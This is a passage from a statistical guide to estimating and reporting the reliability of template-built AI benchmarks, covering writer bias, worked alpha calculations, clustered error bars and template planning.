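Rankings can change when the model that writes the items is also being tested. In the translation study, each of the three models ranked first when it both wrote the texts and judged the translations. But the gaps between three weaker open models were large enough that their order (Gemma 3, Mistral Large, then Qwen 3) stayed the same whichever model did the writing and judging.

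*CSWBench* (2026), a test of creative writing that mixes languages, used either GPT-5.6-Sol or Qwen3.7-Max to construct the prompts and annotate events. The choice of model affected the scores, but the ranking of twelve models stayed broadly the same. This check used only 20 starting examples.

The results of Yuan and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the writer's effect. They measured how closely models' scores on generated mathematics benchmarks followed their scores on a human-written one, while keeping the number of items fixed and changing the number of writers. If each writer's effect on the models is independent of the others', pooling T writers divides the variance from these effects by T:

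squared correlation = c ÷ (1 + w/T)

Here w is the writer-specific variance divided by all the other variance in the scores, and c is a constant. The correlation was 0.837 with one writer and 0.909 with three, which gives a w of about 0.30. The formula then predicts 0.933 for seven writers, and the measured value was 0.937.

A w of 0.30 means that about 23% of the variance in scores on a single writer's benchmark is specific to that writer. A split-half estimate would count all of it as true variance. The 23% is approximate because it comes from averages over many combinations of writers and test-takers. It may also be too low for a benchmark that one model writes alone, because other models reworded the items used here and helped correct their answer keys.

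Adding items from the same writers didn't reduce the advantage models had on their own questions. With equal shares from each writer, the advantage stayed at about 0.021 when the benchmark quadrupled in size. Going from three writers to seven cut it from 0.031 to 0.008. Much of that drop came from each model's own items shrinking from a third of the benchmark to a seventh.

### Bias towards one family and correlated errors in general

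A bias towards one model family is a kind of correlated error, and it can change the ranking while barely affecting the reliability coefficient. Suppose an author's style adds 5 points to the score of one model out of 20. The bias adds about 1.2 to the variance across models. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points (a variance of 100), the reliability estimate will be too high by about 0.01, but the favoured model may move up several places. If the standard deviation is 2 points, the bias makes up over a fifth of the variance.

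Correlated errors need not favour any model family. An author who often uses double negatives, for example, might lower the scores of several models from different companies. Excluding models from the writer's family would remove a family bias but not this effect, so a ranking may still depend on who wrote the items even if the writer has no advantage.

Neither study of model-written benchmarks shows whether models from the same family as the writer also score higher. Yuan and colleagues included both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but focused on each model's advantage on its own items. Both studies also used models that are now old to write the items. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes in their answer keys, which would remove the largest source of bias that Yuan and colleagues found. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with newer models.

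There is even less evidence on human authors. To measure the effect of one person's habits, a researcher would need several people to write items to the same specification and the same models to answer all of them. The researcher could then compare splits that mix the authors in each half with splits that keep each author's items in one half. None of these studies did this for human or model writers.

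## How should the reliability of a template-built benchmark be estimated and reported?

Developers should calculate reliability from template averages instead of single items, unless their conclusions cover only the templates in the benchmark. They should also report the standard error of measurement in points, an interval around each figure and a description of the models they tested. With few templates or few models, the interval can be so wide that the coefficient is almost uninformative.

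### Are the templates the whole target or a sample?

Suppose an English grammar test has one template for each of 12 constructions, such as subject–verb agreement and reflexive pronouns. Its developer can reasonably treat the templates as fixed, because the 12 constructions define what the test measures and a new edition would cover the same 12 with different words. A model's weakness with reflexive pronouns is therefore part of its true score. The developer also didn't draw the constructions at random from a larger pool, so treating them as a random sample would be inaccurate.

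Treating the templates as fixed is much harder to defend in a test of mathematical reasoning. Another developer would write 20 different word problems, and people who quote the score want to know how a model will do on problems of their own. These templates aren't a random sample either, but any conclusion beyond the benchmark requires an assumption like random sampling. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as draws from an unseen "super-population" in order to study the underlying skill. If a developer's templates lean towards one kind of problem, no standard error will reveal it. But treating the templates as fixed also leaves out the ordinary variation between sets of templates.

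The same disagreement exists in writing assessment. In *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory*, Huebner, Skar and Huang analyse 419 pupils' texts that two raters marked on eight scales, such as spelling and organisation. Some researchers treat such scales as fixed because any repeat of the test would use the same ones. Others treat them as a sample because fixing them limits the conclusions to the scales used. In the paper's formulas, fixing the scales can only raise the coefficient, because the pupil-by-scale effect then counts as true variance, as the model-by-template effect does when templates are fixed. A developer who wants a high coefficient therefore has a reason to call the templates fixed, so the choice should depend on what the developer claims about the scores.

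A grammar test can need both treatments, because the constructions may be fixed while the wording of each template is only one of many ways to test its construction. If each construction has only one template, nobody can tell whether a model has trouble with reflexive pronouns or just with one sentence pattern. Using two or more templates per construction solves this, and a suitable split then includes every construction in both halves, with different templates in each.

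Treating fixed categories as a sample also causes errors. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, sorted 500 competition mathematics problems into 35 combinations of subject and difficulty level. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the target score only 58% of the time when the mix of combinations changed from one draw of problems to the next, but 99% of the time when the mix stayed the same. The intervals therefore needed widening to allow for differences between combinations only when the mix changed.

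NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report from the US standards agency, makes a similar distinction for single scores. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider population of similar questions. These measures need different intervals, and two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. For a template-built benchmark, the developer still has to specify whether "similar" means new values in the same templates or new templates.

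### Calculating the coefficient

The results file should record the model, item and template for every answer. It should also record the original question behind each template, because different templates can share one. For example, GSM-Symbolic's three difficulty levels all come from the same 100 questions. When Qiu first divided its templates into two supposedly separate sets within each level, 28 to 37 of the roughly 35 original questions in the smaller set also appeared in the larger one.

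The next step is to average each model's marks within each template. In this invented example, six models answer 100 items from each of four templates. The table shows the percentage correct.

| Model | Pencils | Dice | Trains | Discounts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 80 | 90 | 75 | 85 |
| B | 85 | 90 | 65 | 80 | 80 |
| C | 90 | 60 | 80 | 70 | 75 |
| D | 60 | 75 | 75 | 50 | 65 |
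| E | 70 | 45 | 60 | 65 | 60 |
| F | 50 | 70 | 50 | 50 | 55 |
| Average | 75 | 70 | 70 | 65 | 70 |

The six models' averages have a variance of 140. To find how much of this is error, one predicts each cell from the model's average and the template's difficulty. Model B averages 80 and the trains template is of average difficulty, so the prediction is 80. The actual score is 65, which leaves a residual of −15. The squared residuals of all 24 cells add up to 1,900. Dividing by the 15 degrees of freedom (one less than the number of models times one less than the number of templates) gives a residual variance of 126.7. A model's overall score averages four templates, so its error variance is 126.7 ÷ 4, or 31.7. The rest of the 140, 108.3, is true variance:

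reliability for new templates = 108.3 ÷ 140 = 0.774

This is coefficient alpha with the four template averages in place of items. The Stanford AIMS Lab gives equivalent formulas for a table of models by items.

Splits that keep each template whole lead to the same figure. Four templates can form two pairs in three ways.

| Templates in one half | Split-half correlation | Spearman–Brown | Flanagan–Rulon |
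|---|---|---|---|
| Pencils and dice | 0.843 | 0.915 | 0.911 |
| Pencils and trains | 0.578 | 0.733 | 0.714 |
| Pencils and discounts | 0.548 | 0.708 | 0.696 |
| Average | | 0.785 | 0.774 |

A developer who used only the first split would have reported a reliability above 0.91. Alpha doesn't depend on the choice of split. Anyone who prefers Spearman–Brown can reasonably average its estimates over a few hundred random splits instead.

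The residual variance of 126.7 combines the model-by-template effect with chance variation from which 100 siblings the program generated. The chance variation can be estimated from the sibling scores and subtracted. If a model gets a share p of a template's items right, its sampling variance in that cell is about p(1 − p) ÷ 99. This averages 19.1 squared points over the 24 cells, which leaves 107.6 for the model-by-template effect, or a standard deviation of 10.4 points. If some siblings are harder for every model, the 19.1 is slightly too high, because it includes differences in difficulty that all the models share.

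With these figures, the developer can calculate the reliability for each kind of conclusion. A third case, between the two extremes, is when the templates are a random sample from a finite list. Qiu then uses the standard correction from survey sampling, which multiplies the template part of the error by 1 − t/T, where t is the number of templates sampled and T is the number on the list.

| Templates the conclusions cover | Reliability | Standard error of measurement (points) |
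|---|---|---|
| These four only | 0.966 | 2.2 |
| A list of eight, from which the developer drew these four at random | 0.870 | 4.3 |
| An unlimited supply | 0.774 | 5.6 |

Statistical software can estimate all the variance components at once from the individual answers. The statistical model should include effects for AI models, templates, items within templates, and combinations of AI model and template, with templates as a random factor. Huebner and Lucht, in *Generalizability Theory in R*, explain how to run such analyses with free software and note that the subjects need not be human. For right-or-wrong items, analysts often use a logistic version, whose variances are on the log-odds scale. A reliability computed directly from these variances is therefore not the reliability of the percentage correct.

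### When templates differ in size

Suppose the pencils template had 310 of the 400 items and the other three had 30 each. If every item counts equally, the pencils template makes up 77.5% of the score. The model-by-template effects then contribute their variance, Vpt, times the sum of the templates' squared shares of the score. That sum is 0.62 here and 0.25 for four equal templates. In this respect, the benchmark is equivalent to one with 1 ÷ 0.62, or about 1.6, equal templates.

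The simplest solution is to give every template the same weight by averaging the template averages. Alpha computed on those averages then describes the score that the developer reports. Equal weighting changes the score, so the developer should choose the weights before seeing which models benefit.

If the published score has to count every item equally, alpha on the numbers of right answers per template will usually be too low, because larger templates have a wider range of scores. Raju's coefficient corrects for this, as it does for halves of unequal length:

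reliability = sum of covariances between different templates ÷ ((1 − sum of squared shares) × variance of total scores)

The sum counts each pair of templates twice. Like the two-part version, the formula assumes that a template's true-score spread grows in proportion to its number of items. The alternative is to estimate the variance components from the individual answers. Simple formulas for balanced tables don't apply here, but *Unbalanced and Missing Data Generalizability Analyses* (Smith and Kline, 2025) provides a tutorial on the methods that do.

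### How precise is the coefficient?

If scores and errors are roughly normal, a standard formula based on the F distribution gives a 95% interval of 0.19 to 0.96 around the estimate of 0.774. If the same estimate came from 60 unrelated models instead of six, the interval would be 0.66 to 0.85.

Real studies can be just as imprecise. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) estimated how consistently five models ranked on safety across four benchmarks and four scaffolds. The coefficient was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879, so the researchers concluded that they could not tell whether the reliability was close to zero or very good.

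The standard error of measurement is usually easier to estimate than reliability, which also depends on how much the models truly differ. In the invented example, the standard error is 5.6 points, with an interval of 4.2 to 8.7, but six models provide little evidence about their true differences. Anand (2026) met the same problem in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, a study of AI judges with 42 systems and 350,000 judgments. The smallest difference between systems that the study could detect had an interval of about 7% either way, whereas the interval for the variance between systems was more than 100% of the estimate. Anand therefore reports the detectable difference as the main result and the coefficient only as an interval.

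Many researchers get such intervals by bootstrapping. They resample the data with replacement, recalculate the coefficient each time and take the middle 95% of the results. What they should resample depends on the conclusion they want to draw. For a conclusion about models of a certain kind, they should resample models, as *Safety Under Scaffolding* did. If they only want to rank six particular models, those models are fixed and the uncertainty comes from the templates, so they should resample templates.

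Resampling templates can inflate alpha, because a template that appears twice in a resample correlates perfectly with its own copy. In the invented example, resampled alphas would centre on about 0.85 instead of 0.77. Leaving out one template at a time avoids this problem and shows how much the estimate depends on each template. Alpha then ranges from 0.57 without the pencils template to 0.87 without the dice template, whereas the Spearman–Brown formula predicts about 0.72 for any three templates.

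If models A to F were two versions each from three developers, they wouldn't count as six independent models, so the researcher should resample whole developers. But one resample in nine would contain the same developer three times, and no method can get a useful interval from three independent units. With a larger set of models, researchers can separate differences between families from differences within them. Hardy and colleagues do this in *AI Cartography* by grouping models by base architecture and generation when they divide up the variance.

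### Error bars on a single score

Most benchmark reports give an error bar for each model's score instead of a reliability coefficient. Miller's paper introduced many AI researchers to clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences for questions that come in groups:

clustered standard error = √(ordinary standard error² + sum over sibling pairs of the product of their deviations ÷ n²)

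Each deviation is the mark on an item minus the model's average, n is the number of items, and the sum counts every pair in both orders. If a model often gets siblings right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. On real results from Anthropic's models, the clustered standard errors were 3.05 times the ordinary ones for DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, but only 1.10 times for RACE-H, which has about three per passage. For MGSM, which repeats each mathematics problem in several languages, the ratio was 1.88.

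In the invented example, Model B's average of 80% has an ordinary standard error of 2.0 points and a clustered one of 4.7. Even 4.7 is probably too small, because the formula measures how far the template averages lie from the model's own observed average, which is always nearer to them than the unknown true score is. With T equal templates, this underestimates the variance by a fraction 1/T on average, and correcting for it raises the standard error to 5.4 points. The usual multiplier of 1.96 is also too low because the standard error is itself uncertain. With four templates, the multiplier should be 3.18. The 95% interval then extends 17 points either way, compared with 9 points using the uncorrected error and 1.96.

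Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested clustered standard errors on thousands of small simulated benchmarks with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, arranged in groups. They checked how often each kind of interval contained the true score. Both ordinary and clustered intervals contained it too rarely on small benchmarks. Only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups produced intervals that contained it about as often as they should at every size.

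The method draws 10,000 possible pairs of values, one for the model's overall success rate and one for how much the groups differ. It weights each pair by how well it explains the number of right answers in each group, then resamples the success rates according to those weights and takes the middle 95%. The calculation needs about ten lines of code.

The Bayesian method had an advantage in this comparison because Bowyer and colleagues generated the data from the same distributions it assumes. It also did well when they tried other distributions of success rates, but they appear to have kept its strong assumption about how much the groups differ. That assumption gives the intraclass correlation (how alike a model's results on siblings are) a 50% chance of being above 0.59 and only a 2% chance of being below 0.20. This suits templates where a model gets nearly all the siblings right or nearly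 all of them wrong. For a benchmark like DiagnosticIQ, where the correlation is about 0.2, the method's intervals would probably be too wide if there were only a few templates.

An error bar on one score also differs from the standard error of measurement in that it includes the chance that new templates would be harder for every model, which doesn't affect their ranking. To compare two models, Miller recommends applying the clustered formula to their paired differences. Model A's leads over Model B on the four templates are 10, −10, 25 and −5 points, an average of 5. With the small-sample correction, the standard error of that average lead is 7.9 points. Multiplying the standard error of measurement, 5.6 points, by √2 gives almost the same figure, about 8.

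### How many templates to plan for

Qiu tested the effect of drawing the same number of items from fewer templates. A small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, answered GSM-Symbolic items many times. Qiu then drew 1,000 benchmarks of 100 items for each of four designs and checked how often 95% intervals contained the model's score on the full pool.

| Design | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Coverage of ordinary intervals | Coverage when resampling templates |
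|---|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 item each | 2.7 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 templates, 2 items each | 3.9 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 templates, 5 items each | 6.6 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 templates, 10 items each | 9.2 | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary intervals stayed about 13.5 points wide in all four designs, while the real uncertainty more than tripled. Resampling whole templates helped, but ten templates are too few for a good estimate of how much templates differ.

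Earlier results can provide that information. Qiu estimated the intraclass correlation from 15 other questions and used it to widen the ordinary intervals, which brought coverage to between 93% and 98% for the three designs with repeated templates. The correction worked less well for scores that count a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds, with coverage of only 76% for ten templates.

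The pilot results also predicted how much precision a benchmark would lose with fewer templates. They predicted that the standard deviation would be 3.49 times as large with ten templates as with 100, and the measured ratio was 3.52. These are medians over 20 ways of dividing the questions, and single predictions were off by between −13% and +16%. The textbook formula predicted a ratio of only 2.77 because it does not account for the 100-template design using up much of a limited pool.

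A team can plan this way without a pilot if other systems' results are public. SWE-bench Verified has 500 coding tasks from 12 software projects. When the tasks came from two or more projects, results from ten earlier systems predicted the typical loss of precision for 119 others to within 3%, and results from three were nearly as good. But many of these systems share a base model, so the prediction might be less accurate for an unusual new one. Qiu also warns that the correlation varies between models and that the study doesn't show whether an estimate from one model works for another on GSM-Symbolic.

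Qiu's figures apply to one model's score, so they include difficulty that all models share. A developer who mainly wants to compare models should plan with the residual variance from a table like the one above. In that example, a reliability of 0.90 for new templates would require either 11 templates with 100 items each (1,100 items) or 25 templates with 10 items each (250 items). Because the true variance among six models is uncertain, a target in points is safer. A standard error of measurement of 2 points would require 32 templates with 100 items each.

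### What a report should state

Many papers leave out basic information about error. Anand audited 628 AI papers and found that fewer than one in four stated whether the researchers had run an evaluation more than once. Between 46% and 67% reported any uncertainty, depending on whether people or AI models coded the papers.

The effects of some choices, such as the scoring method and the temperature (how randomly a model picks its words), never average out, however many items or templates a benchmark has. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends repeating the analysis with other settings for these choices and reporting how much the result changes. The same applies to the choice of AI judges. In Anand's study, the highest reliability that a single judge could reach on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, was 0.600 when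 the pool of judges included weak and outdated models and 0.798 when it contained only current ones.

Repeated runs also need a check that each reply is new. Anand's first attempt to measure the judges' consistency failed because the software returned a stored copy of the earlier reply in 99.8% of repeats, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.

A report on a template-built benchmark should state:

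- the number of templates, the number of items from each, and how many original questions the templates come from
- whether the conclusions cover the same templates, a longer list or new templates in general
- how the researchers split the items, which formula they used and how many splits they averaged
- the reliability for the same templates and for new ones, with intervals and a note of what they resampled
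- the standard error of measurement in points
- which models they tested, how many families these belong to and how widely their scores range
- the prompt format, temperature, scoring method and number of runs
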